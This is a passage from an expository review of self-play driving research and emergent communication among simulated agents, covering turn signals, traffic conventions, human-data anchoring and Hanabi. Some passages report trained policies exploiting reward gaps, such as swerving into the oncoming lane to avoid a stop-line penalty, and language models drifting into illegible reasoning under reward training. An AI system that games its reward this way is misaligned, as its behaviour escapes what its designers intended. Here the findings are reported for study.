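*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of training, done at Apple on a far larger scale. The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network of six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

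At each step the policy picks one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. It observes the size, position, heading and velocity of nearby road users, but not their goals or driving style. If the researchers had added a lamp to the actions but not to the observations, no other road user would have seen it, and its advantage would have been exactly zero.

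The reward has nine terms. Three reward reaching goals, making progress, and driving in the lane's direction and near its centre. The other six penalize collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and delay. The researchers varied the weights at random for each road user, so that some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. They call this reward minimalistic, but later researchers have cited it as an example of laborious reward engineering.

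Because Gigaflow included rewards for lane direction and red lights, it can't show whether those conventions would arise without such rewards. The policy also didn't have to choose a side of the road. It observes the direction of each lane, and the researchers randomly mirrored the training maps, so it learned to drive on whichever side the map required. It later did well on recorded roads from both left-driving and right-driving places.

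The cars learned to take turns, although no reward term specified how. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. Early in training, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. Later, those on the right got through while those on the left stayed stuck, and after about 90 million kilometres of training all of them merged reliably. They also learned to merge alternately, like the teeth of a zip, and to get out of occasional gridlock.

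To take turns in this way, the policy has to read cues in how other cars move. The researchers checked this with a scripted oncoming car that held a constant speed in some tests but not in others. The policy turned left when the car yielded and waited otherwise. It is harder to tell whether the policy also moves in certain ways because others will respond. A car that edges forward into a gap may cause another driver to give way, but it also gets closer to its goal. Lowe and colleagues separated the two explanations for messages by scrambling the messages during training. The equivalent here would be to train cars among others that can't respond to their movements and see whether they still edge forward. The Gigaflow study reports no such comparison.

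The researchers also made some drivers unreliable on purpose, so that the policy would learn to drive defensively and not depend on others' cooperation for safety. Up to 10 per cent braked hard at arbitrary moments, and up to 5 per cent occasionally failed to see other vehicles. Defensive driving is sensible on a real road, but it may also weaken any signalling that could develop, because drivers gain less from making their intentions clear when others put little trust in what they seem about to do.

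The finished policy, trained without any human data, beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. In a long simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Every other road user in that simulation was a copy of the same policy, set to drive safely. In the benchmarks, the surrounding cars mostly followed simple rules for lane-keeping and distance. Neither kind of traffic can misunderstand a car the way a person can. The policy also scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely simulated driving resembles recorded human driving, ahead of several models trained by imitation.

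### Traffic rules on a map of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar policy on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy it. The policy controls only steering and acceleration. It observes the size, position and speed of up to 63 nearby objects and the state of the traffic lights, but not the lights on other cars. On a real street, separate software would have to operate the car's indicators, and the policy could not respond to those of other cars.

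Their two networks are each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and performed much worse, scoring 30 and 29 out of 100 on one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, where Gigaflow scored 93. The study is useful mainly because the researchers watched the failures one by one and then tested separately which traffic rules the policy had learned.

The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24 per cent, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had no reason in training to stop at an empty junction, because the researchers treated every stop line on the map as a yield line and didn't penalise crossing one. So it learned the purpose of the rule fairly well, but not the behaviour that human drivers expect. A driver who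 sees a car roll past a stop sign may take this as a cue that it isn't going to yield.

About 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations happened when the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully in the junction when the light turns red, whereas the training penalized only touching the line during red. In the other 16 per cent, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line, because the simulated stop line covered only the lane that leads into the junction.

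The later tests on the Tartu map concerned the rules themselves and used the transformer, which drove better than the other network. In each of 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if neither had changed speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario, where the side-road car yielded instead.

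The cars therefore settled who went first by other means, presumably from their positions and speeds. This works well when every car runs the same policy. But a human on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait, and has no reason to slow down for it. The Tartu policy, trained with partners that often do slow down, could pull out in front of that driver. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on others' cooperation as one of its weaknesses.

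The policy sometimes got stuck with cars it hadn't trained with, for much the same reason. In CARLA, it would pull out to pass a car in front while one of the simulator's own cars was approaching. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, but then neither moved to clear the way. Two human drivers in this position would flash their lights, wave or start to reverse.

In a test of turning lanes, the car started 128 scenarios in the wrong lane for its turn and changed lanes in time in all but one. For right turns it usually moved over early and gradually, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. With no indicator, the sideways movement would be the first sign a driver behind would get of its intention. The UN rules on driver assistance, by contrast, require three seconds of signalling before a lane change begins.

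The policy also behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. It stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians who stood waiting. It let 85 per cent of those who walked across go first, usually by driving past behind them and rarely by stopping. All the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths in both training and testing, so the policy could gain nothing by showing them what it was about to do.

Like Gigaflow's cars, the Tartu cars differed in their rewards. Each car's penalty for collisions was drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the other cars couldn't see it. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a penalty below 0.1, compared with the 19 per cent expected if collisions were unrelated to penalties. The other cars could recognise a reckless driver only from how it moved, and evidently they often did so too late.

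### Which side to pass on

Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their right or both to their left. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) studied this choice in simulated robots that had to reach their goals quickly without colliding. Each robot could see the others' positions, velocities and sizes but not their goals, and could communicate only through its movement.

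The robots developed preferences for passing on one side or the other, although nobody had specified any. In an earlier version of the method, two identical robots that swapped places both kept to the right, but two robots of different sizes and speeds kept to the left. People choose a side regardless of the size of the person they meet. The researchers say the robots' preferences depended largely on the network's random starting point and the situations that came up in training. Robots trained in groups of up to four kept right when they met but also tended to overtake on the right, a mixture of two human conventions.

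The researchers added a small penalty to the reward to get a consistent convention. For the right-handed version, a robot lost points whenever an oncoming robot was close by on its right, and similar penalties covered crossing and overtaking. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which pairs of robots followed the right-handed rule.

| Training | Keeping right when meeting | Right-handed rule when crossing | Overtaking on the left |
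|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| Left-handed penalty | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| Right-handed penalty | 98 | 85 | 83 |

The penalty didn't have to be precise. When the researchers made the penalized zones 30 per cent smaller, training took longer but produced much the same behaviour, because a slight bias is enough to decide between two equally good options. With the penalty, the robots took an average of about 0.3 seconds longer per trip than they would have driving straight to the goal, compared with 0.27 seconds without it. They broke the convention when following it would have meant a long detour.

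Chen and colleagues then put the right-handed policy on a real robot and sent it on ten trips through a busy university building at walking speed. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it, mostly students and visitors who had nothing to do with the project. Unlike most simulated traffic, these bystanders could react to the robot. The safety driver never had to take over, but the researchers didn't measure whether people knew in advance on which side the robot would pass, and people may have walked around it without knowing.

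A hand-written penalty works if someone knows the convention and can describe it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, looked for a way to learn a convention from a few examples. They trained groups of ten cars to reach goals on a small grid without colliding, and repeated the training 20 times. In some runs all the cars learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. A car from a left-driving run did badly among nine from a right-driving run. Researchers later used this kind of test, called cross-play, on card-playing agents.

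Their remedy was to show each car a few actions by the drivers it would later join. Car *i* then maximizes

$$J_i = R_i + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here *R* is the reward from the game, *D* is the set of observed situations *s* with the action *a* that the driver took in each, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the car's policy gives to that action. The sum is highest when the policy would choose the same actions as the drivers, and λ sets the sum's weight. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough to make the cars choose the right side, though far too few to teach a car to drive by imitation alone.

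A few examples are enough because self-play strengthens whichever convention has a head start. Once most cars drive on the right, each of them does best by driving on the right too. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, in games where a convention becomes more attractive as others follow it, starting from a policy corrected by the observations can only enlarge the basin of the observed convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) makes a similar point about starting self-play from a network already trained on such data.

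Permanently forcing the policy to follow the examples is risky. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who chose the same. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, leaving the group stuck in a split it would otherwise have avoided. The weight λ can shrink towards zero during training to prevent this, though a fixed weight didn't cause this problem in the experiments.

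In another experiment, a speaker had 20 symbols with which to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, which allows 6,840 different codes. The speaker could learn the existing code from recorded examples alone, but the listener also needed self-play because it had to learn to move to the right place. By analogy, a car might learn when to use its own indicator by imitation but need practice in traffic to learn how to respond to other cars' indicators.

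The other experiment was a version of the Stag Hunt. Two agents could each collect plants worth one point, or catch a stag worth five points to both if they reached it together. Hunting the stag alone earned nothing, so agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. They often did when given examples from a hunting partner. Turn signals pose the same difficulty. Signalling is useful only if other drivers watch for signals, which they have no reason to do unless drivers signal. A population that does neither is stable, and self-play that starts there may well stay there even when the cars have lamps and can see them.

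### Half an hour of human driving

Recent methods for cars also use human data to choose among conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) started from a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward doesn't rule out driving on the wrong side or in reverse, so they added a small amount of recorded human driving instead of more reward terms.

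First they trained a network by imitation on 200 recordings of nine seconds each, 30 minutes in all, of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. They then froze this network, which they call the anchor, and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right)\right]$$

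θ stands for the adjustable weights of the new policy π. The first term is the loss of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and training lowers it by making actions with a positive advantage more likely. In the second term, τ is the anchor and *o* is what a car observes at a given moment. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the observations that the new policy itself encounters while driving (their distribution is written ρ), so the anchor also has a say in situations that the recordings never showed. The weight λ was 0.075.

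The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the policy's choices are from the anchor's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

The divergence is zero if the anchor and the policy give every action the same probability. The order of the two matters. If, in some situation, the anchor lets another car in half the time and the policy does so only 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.61. If the anchor lets the car in 99 per cent of the time and the policy half the time, the divergence is only 0.64. The penalty is therefore largest for a policy that has nearly stopped doing something people often do.

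*SPACeR* (2025) had already used a model of human driving to guide self-play, but that model was large and had been trained on all 500,000 scenarios in Waymo's public training data. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little data would be enough. They tested the trained policies in 10,000 new scenarios from the same source, in which one car followed the policy and all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

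| Per cent of scenarios | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions where the policy's car was at fault | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| All collisions | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Leaving the road | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Goal reached with neither | 96.7 | 96.8 |

At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds and became less severe, but the policy left the road more often, and the share of fully successful trips hardly changed. The at-fault collision rate was 0.6 per cent with three hours of data and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours, so more data made little difference. The anchor alone succeeded in 37 per cent of scenarios, so most of the driving skill must have come from self-play.

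The human data mainly affected driving style. Policies trained by self-play alone reached their goals in 3.8 seconds on average. Those also anchored to human data took 6.4 seconds, left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions. This style makes a car easier to predict, with or without signal lights.

The anchor penalty also kept the policy close to human driving as training went on. Without it, the policy's distance from human driving grew throughout training, even though it became about as good at its task as the anchored policy.

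*TerraZero* (2026) objects that an imitation term ties a policy to recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring freely beyond it. This is a reasonable concern for driving skill, since people are not the best possible drivers. It is a weaker objection for conventions, because a better convention is no use if nobody else knows it.

### Replayed drivers cannot react

The drop from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent shows that the policy fits in better with the way people move, but not that people understand it, because a replayed driver follows the recording whatever the other car does. If the policy's car drifts towards the next lane, no replayed driver brakes or makes room. A car could behave very misleadingly and still do well, as long as it stayed clear of the recorded paths.

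Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, without self-play. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rates in the replay test, between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, but did worse among copies of themselves, which do react. A good replay score therefore partly reflects having learned to drive among cars that never respond.

The at-fault figures also leave out collisions in which the driving of the policy's car misled someone behind, who then ran into it, because the car counts as at fault only if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6 per cent for self-play alone and 1.3 per cent with human data. Some of that increase may be chance, and some may come from the calmer driving, since a replayed car can't slow down for one that waits longer than the recorded driver did. A real driver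 usually would slow down, so these extra collisions are weak evidence about safety on the road. Testing whether others understand the car would need people, or at least simulated drivers with human habits, who watch it and act on what they expect it to do.

### What an anchor would do for a lamp

An anchor could in principle preserve the use of turn signals if the simulator had lamps. Until recently, self-play in driving relied on lists of numbers for positions and speeds, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains from images instead. Images don't necessarily include lamps either. *Pictura* (2026) gains its speed by drawing only boxes, lanes and lines, so a lamp would have to be added deliberately, perhaps as another coloured box.

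The recordings would also have to show the cars' signal lights. Cornelisse and colleagues inferred the human drivers' actions from how far each car moved and turned in a tenth of a second, which doesn't show whether an indicator was on. If the recordings included the lights, the anchor would learn how often people signal in each situation, and the penalty would pull the policy towards the same rate even if no simulated driver ever looked at the lights.

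Suppose that the anchor signals 90 per cent of its lane changes, that the lamp is a separate output, and that signalling brings no reward. Under self-play alone, the entropy bonus would eventually leave the lamp on half the time. With the weights that Cornelisse and colleagues used, 0.075 for the anchor penalty and 0.001 for the entropy bonus, the signalling rate would settle at about 89.7 per cent. If random noise in training moved the rate, the penalty would pull it back.

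The penalty would also preserve the drivers' omissions, and it wouldn't prevent a false signal whose reward exceeded the penalty.

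## Simulated agents that are given a channel and must invent its use

In most self-play traffic simulations, cars can signal only by moving. Other researchers give simulated agents a separate channel, such as a lamp or a few numbers that other agents receive, and let the messages acquire meaning during training. They call the result emergent communication. These agents are in much the same position as a driving network with an indicator output but no rule for using it.

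### Twelve cars on a highway

*Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving* (Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues, 2018) compared cars without messages, cars with a hand-designed protocol and cars that had to work out their own. Each episode put twelve cars on a highway without lane markings. A car gained 60 points for reaching its exit, lost 60 for crashing or missing the exit, and lost half a point at every time step. Every car used the same policy, which took as input that car's exit, speed and position, and 18 lidar distances to its surroundings.

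The hand-designed message followed a standard the US government proposed in 2017 for radio messages between vehicles. It contained 21 numbers, including the sender's position, speed, heading, recent path and steering angle, and whether it was braking hard. It left out the exit the car was heading for, so it described what the car was doing but gave only indirect clues to what the car would do next.

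The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their exits. Fog shortened the range of the lidar.

| Trained in | Tested in | No messages | Hand-designed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Clear weather | Fog | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Some fog | Clear weather | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| Some fog | Fog | 70.3 | 85.7 |

Messages greatly improved safety for cars that had trained with fog, but made almost no difference for cars that trained and drove in clear weather. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that their cars obeyed traffic lights more when they saw badly. Successful cars with messages took 8 to 12 per cent more steps to reach their exits, though Resnick and colleagues suggest that the protocol would let cars go faster.

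The fog figures are also a little odd. According to the paper, only a tenth of the episodes in the foggy test had fog. Even if every car had failed in those episodes, the success rate without messages would have fallen only from 93.0 to 83.7 per cent, but the paper reports 83.0.

The researchers tried two forms of emergent communication. In one, each car sent a fixed number of values of its own choosing. In the other, each car chose which of the twelve fields of the hand-designed message to send. They expected the first to beat the hand-designed protocol and the second at least to match it. Neither did better than the hand-designed protocol, and in many runs the cars avoided crashing by turning in one place for the whole episode.

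Resnick and colleagues give no figures for these runs, call them preliminary and describe their training as unstable, so the runs are weak evidence against emergent communication in general. The failure of the second form is still informative because training missed a good solution that existed: a policy that always sent every field would have reproduced the hand-designed protocol exactly.

### Why neither side starts

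A smaller game shows why a useful signal is hard to find. A lead car is about to turn left or right, with equal probability, and can have its lamp on or off. A follower sees only the lamp and picks a direction. Both earn +1 if the follower picks the lead car's direction and −1 otherwise.

Let *x* be the probability that the lamp is on before a left turn minus the probability that it is on before a right turn. Let *y* be the probability that the follower picks left when the lamp is on minus the probability that it does so when the lamp is off. The lead car's choice then changes the follower's probability of picking left by *x* times *y*, and this product is also the average reward:

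$$\mathbb{E}[r] = xy$$

An untrained lead car uses its lamp almost at random, and an untrained follower mostly ignores it, so *x* and *y* both start near zero. The lead car has no reason to change how it uses the lamp while *y* is zero, because its reward would stay the same, and the follower likewise has no reason to start watching while *x* is zero. In general, the reward rises with *x* at a rate of *y*, and with *y* at a rate of *x*, so how fast each car can learn is limited by the other's current behavior.

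In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) analysed a similar game and found that the sender's expected learning signal is zero for every message until a protocol exists. They add that a sender can learn to avoid a good message if it tries it before the receiver can interpret the message and the outcome is bad.

In the lamp game, chance will eventually push *x* and *y* away from zero, and each then helps the other grow. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that signalling is harder to establish in many other tasks. If the listener has one clearly best action when it hears nothing, it should ignore a weak signal.

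Suppose the lead car goes straight on 80 per cent of the time and turns 20 per cent of the time, and the follower has to guess which. Without a lamp, the follower should always guess "straight on". The follower should act on the lamp only if it is more than four times as likely to come on before a turn as before going straight on. A lead car whose lamp is twice as likely to come on before a turn already conveys some information, but gets no extra reward for it. If training includes an entropy bonus, that bonus then pushes the car back towards using the lamp at random.

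### Passing gradients through the channel

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways to train such agents. In reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, each agent finds out by trial and error which messages and actions bring reward. Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, uses more information. A neural network learns from gradients, which show how a small change in each of its weights would change its error. DIAL continues this calculation from the listener's network back into the speaker's:

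1. During training, the speaker sends a continuous number instead of "on" or "off". The channel adds noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The number goes into the listener's network, the listener acts, and the training program computes how far the listener's estimate of the reward was off.
3. The program works out how a slightly higher or lower number would have changed that error, and adjusts the speaker's weights accordingly.
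4. After training, the speaker sends a 1 if its number is above zero and a 0 otherwise. The noise has by then pushed most numbers towards the two extremes, so this rounding loses little.

The speaker thus learns how its message should have differed without trying the alternatives. DIAL also avoids the zero learning signal. Trial and error can detect only a message's average effect, which is zero when the message helps in one case and hurts equally in another. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the listener saw and did in each case, so the cases no longer cancel out.

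One test used a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a message only by setting a light switch. One of them must announce when all have visited. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL found it sooner. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without messages. In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit at a time. DIAL agents developed a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL agents failed.

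This method can't be used when the listener is a human stranger. Step 3 requires the listener's weights and error, which a training program can't get from a cyclist. DIAL also adjusts both the speaker and the listener until they fit each other, but a cyclist won't learn a new code for one car. Eccles and colleagues object that methods of this kind effectively treat several agents as one.

In the lamp game, a stranger who already understands turn signals has a large *y* from the start, unlike an untrained partner, so even a lead car that learns by trial and error gains from signalling at once. It also learns the human code, because the opposite code would lose reward. An engineer could therefore train a car among simulated drivers that respond to indicators as people do, though the car would learn human habits only to the extent that the simulated drivers had them.

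### Signalling without listening

Most early studies looked for communication by checking whether a channel raised the reward or whether messages matched the sender's situation. Lowe and colleagues separated two conditions that such checks can confuse. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does:

$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a$$

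Here *m̄*, *ō* and *ā* are the agent's sequences of messages, observations and actions, and the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". An agent shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent changes its behaviour:

$$\exists\, m:\ \lVert \pi(o,\mathbf{0}) - \pi(o,m) \rVert_\tau > 0$$

The expression compares what the policy π does after observation *o* when the message is empty, **0**, with what it does when the message is *m*. The double bars denote the distance between the courses of action the agent would be expected to follow in each case.

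The lamp game, with left and right turns equally likely, shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. The fourth column gives how much information the lamp carries about the turn, and the fifth gives how much the follower's probability of picking left changes when an experimenter switches the lamp.

| | Lamp on before a left / right turn | Follower picks left with lamp on / off | Information in the lamp, bits | Effect of switching the lamp | Average reward |
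|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling only | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Listening only | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both, same code | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Both, opposite codes | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Lowe and colleagues produced signalling without listening when they scrambled the messages during training. They also tested for listening in agents with a working channel by changing a message while keeping the situation the same. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, the message's influence on the other agent's action was within 2 per cent of its minimum. The agents had little reason to listen, since both could see the payoffs. A separate network predicted a player's action from the payoffs about as well without the message as with it.

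A tally of messages and responses can also miss cases where an agent is using the messages. If a driver responds to the same signal by braking in one situation and speeding up in another, the two responses may cancel out in the average. Cutting the channel after training is no better a test, since a network may fail simply because silence is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing agents trained from scratch with and without the channel, as Resnick and colleagues had done.

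The last row of the table meets both definitions, yet the follower goes the wrong way most of the time. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, and it clearly is for a bystander, since a cyclist who misreads a lamp still counts as listening to it.

### Losses that get communication started

Eccles and colleagues turned the two conditions into training objectives. They added one loss for the speaker and one for the listener, each of which training tries to make as small as possible. The speaker's loss is

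$$L_{ps} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\overline{\pi_M}) - \left(\mathcal{H}(m \mid x) - \mathcal{H}_{\text{target}}\right)^2\right]$$

The entropy 𝓗 measures how unpredictable a message is. The first term favours a speaker that uses all its messages about equally often overall, with a weight of λ. The second keeps the message's unpredictability, given the speaker's history *x*, close to a target, typically half the maximum. A speaker can satisfy both only by sending different messages in different situations. The listener's loss is

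$$L_{pl} = -\sum_a \left| \pi_A(a \mid x) - \overline{\pi}_A(a \mid x') \right|$$

Here *x′* is the listener's history *x* with the messages removed, and the barred policy is an estimate of how the listener would act without messages. The loss falls as messages make more difference to the listener's actions.

In the first test, the speaker saw one handwritten digit and the listener another, and the listener had to name the sum. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could see which of four tunnels held a treasure but couldn't reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the agents developed useful communication.

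| Added losses | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 |
| Listening | 88 | 64 |
| Signalling | 98 | 84 |
| Both | 100 | 94 |

With both losses, the average reward in Treasure Hunt rose from 12.5 to 15.1. In the digit game, the researchers also tracked how much each side stood to gain from the channel during training. The speaker's potential gain rose first with the listening loss, and the listener's rose first with the signalling loss. The lamp game predicts this, since pushing *y* away from zero gives the speaker a reason to signal, and pushing *x* the same way gives the listener a reason to watch.

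Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help in any run of the digit game. This reward gives the speaker no reason to send different messages for different digits, so the listener still learns nothing from the messages.

To confirm that the searcher in Treasure Hunt was using the messages, the researchers replaced them with a constant symbol that usually meant one particular tunnel. In a typical run, the searcher then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 otherwise.

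The losses don't specify what a message should be about. A car whose lamp came on only when it had passengers would satisfy the signalling loss, and so would one that signalled left turns with its right indicator. Even with the losses, many agents learned poor protocols, such as reporting on one tunnel and leaving the partner to search the other three. The tests also covered only fully cooperative tasks. Eccles and colleagues warn that agents with conflicting interests could exploit each other through the channel, a problem that real agents face in the board game Diplomacy.

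### The same two bits

Hand-designed messages still outperform learned ones in recent experiments. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, had two agents with short-range vision each go to a different goal on a grid. The agents never succeeded without messages. They succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with a learned one-bit message, and 99.9 per cent of the time with messages from a module that simulated the sender's next three steps and summarised them. On a larger grid, the success rates were 0, 12.2 and 96.5 per cent.

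The comparison was uneven, because the summary had eight symbols with eight possible values each, or 24 bits. But giving the learned messages more capacity did not help. Of the formats that Hill and colleagues tried, only a single symbol with two or three possible values led to success rates above 1 per cent. In a test on a smaller grid, replacing every learned message with a zero reduced success only from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent, so the messages contributed little to those agents' success.

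Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, gave learned and hand-designed senders the same four symbols, or two bits, and trained each kind 25 times. In their main task, two simulated robot arms moved an object together, but only one was given the target. The arms succeeded 94 per cent of the time with the hand-designed code, 56 per cent with a learned one and 49 per cent in silence. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The best other learning method they tried on this task, a version of RIAL, reached 69 per cent.

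They then started new runs using networks from arms trained with the hand-designed code. The listener had already learned to respond to the four symbols, but the speaker still had to learn to send them. Success rose to 86 per cent. Some of that gain comes from the motor skills that the new runs inherited and from twice as much training in total. Even so, the result shows that two bits are enough and that a speaker can learn to signal by trial and error when the listener already responds to the symbols.

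Agents had no trouble learning a code from scratch when a drone had to tell a ground vehicle where to go. The code worked 98 per cent of the time, and the vehicle never succeeded without messages. The arms completed about half their tasks without messages, so the listener may have done well enough by default that weak signals were not worth using. If so, traffic is more like the arms, since drivers can already learn a lot from how other cars move.

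### Stability and strangers

Researchers seldom test whether a learned protocol lasts. Chauhan and Bera conclude from the runs with an experienced listener that the protocol survives further training. The listener's habits had not decayed after 15 million more steps, but the speaker was still learning during those steps, so the runs do not show what happens to a finished protocol. Early results can also mislead. The learned channel used only one symbol for roughly its first two million steps, and a channel that looked like a failure at 38 per cent could reach 98 per cent by 13 million steps.

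*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) tracked the codes that agents learned throughout training. When agents accepted every message their partners proposed, their codes came to agree closely, but they used far fewer distinct messages and could rarely pick out the right image from them. Measuring agreement alone would have missed this failure. A more selective acceptance rule kept the codes varied and useful.

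Drift is easier to see in human language, because researchers know the original code. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes how language models trained to produce correct final answers begin to write intermediate reasoning that is odd, ungrammatical and occasionally illegible. Imitating human text had kept their wording conventional, but the reward for correct answers does not depend on wording. Although this text is reasoning rather than messages between agents, a car's use of its indicator could drift in the same way.

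Training listeners along with the speaker offers only partial protection. Suppose the lamp also has an unused flashing state. Some copies of a policy start to flash before left turns, the others learn what this means, and all gradually drop the old signal. The reward can stay high throughout, even as a human driver understands the signals less and less.

Some recent work tests learned codes on outsiders, but these are other artificial agents. Chauhan and Bera paired drones and ground vehicles from different training runs, in all 600 combinations, and success fell from 98 to 14 per cent. A simple scripted vehicle that received no messages succeeded 24 per cent of the time, so messages from partners from other runs were worse than none. Translating one run's symbols into another's closed less than a quarter of the gap. Card-playing agents also do worse with partners they did not train with.

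Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, let the outsider learn too. In their game, a sender saw one of two states and sent a signal, and a receiver who couldn't see the state chose one of two actions. The agents took turns in both roles. After 10,000 rounds, pairs always earned the full reward of 1. Yet in about 40 per cent of the 1,000 repetitions, each agent would consistently have chosen the opposite action if it had received its own signal. When a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Groups that had started with three agents returned to 0.99 after a fourth joined.

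The lamp game shows why a third agent helps. Two agents, A and B, coordinate if A's *x* has the same sign as B's *y*, and B's *x* has the same sign as A's *y*. Nothing ties A's *x* to A's own *y*, so A can send one code and read the opposite one. If both also have to coordinate with C, then A's *x* must match C's *y*, C's *y* must match B's *x*, and B's *x* must match A's *y*, so A has to send and read the same code. This works only if each agent meets both of the others. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three apart at first and then let them interact, the reward stayed at 0.71.

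Self-play among copies of one policy imposes the same consistency, since each copy has to understand its own signals. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) therefore includes it in one training scheme, in which agents sometimes play with random partners and sometimes with themselves. But a consistent group can still use the opposite code from everyone outside it. Neither Chauhan and Bera nor Kondylidis and colleagues included people in their tests, though the latter suggest doing so in future experiments.

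## Card-game agents whose signals only their training partners understand

Researchers can use card games to measure precisely how well learned signals work with strangers, because every game ends in a score and a computer can pair any two agents thousands of times. They often use Hanabi, a cooperative game in which each player can see everyone's cards but their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when it discards a card or completes a pile. The team loses one of its three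 lives when a player plays a card out of order. Under the usual research scoring, a team that loses all three gets zero.

Two players who manage to play all 25 cards can give at most 30 hints before the deck runs out. Naming the colour and number of each of those cards separately would take 50. One hint can cover several cards, and good teams also agree on extra meanings for their hints. If two players agree to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, a partner who hears "green" learns both that the card is green and that it is safe to play.

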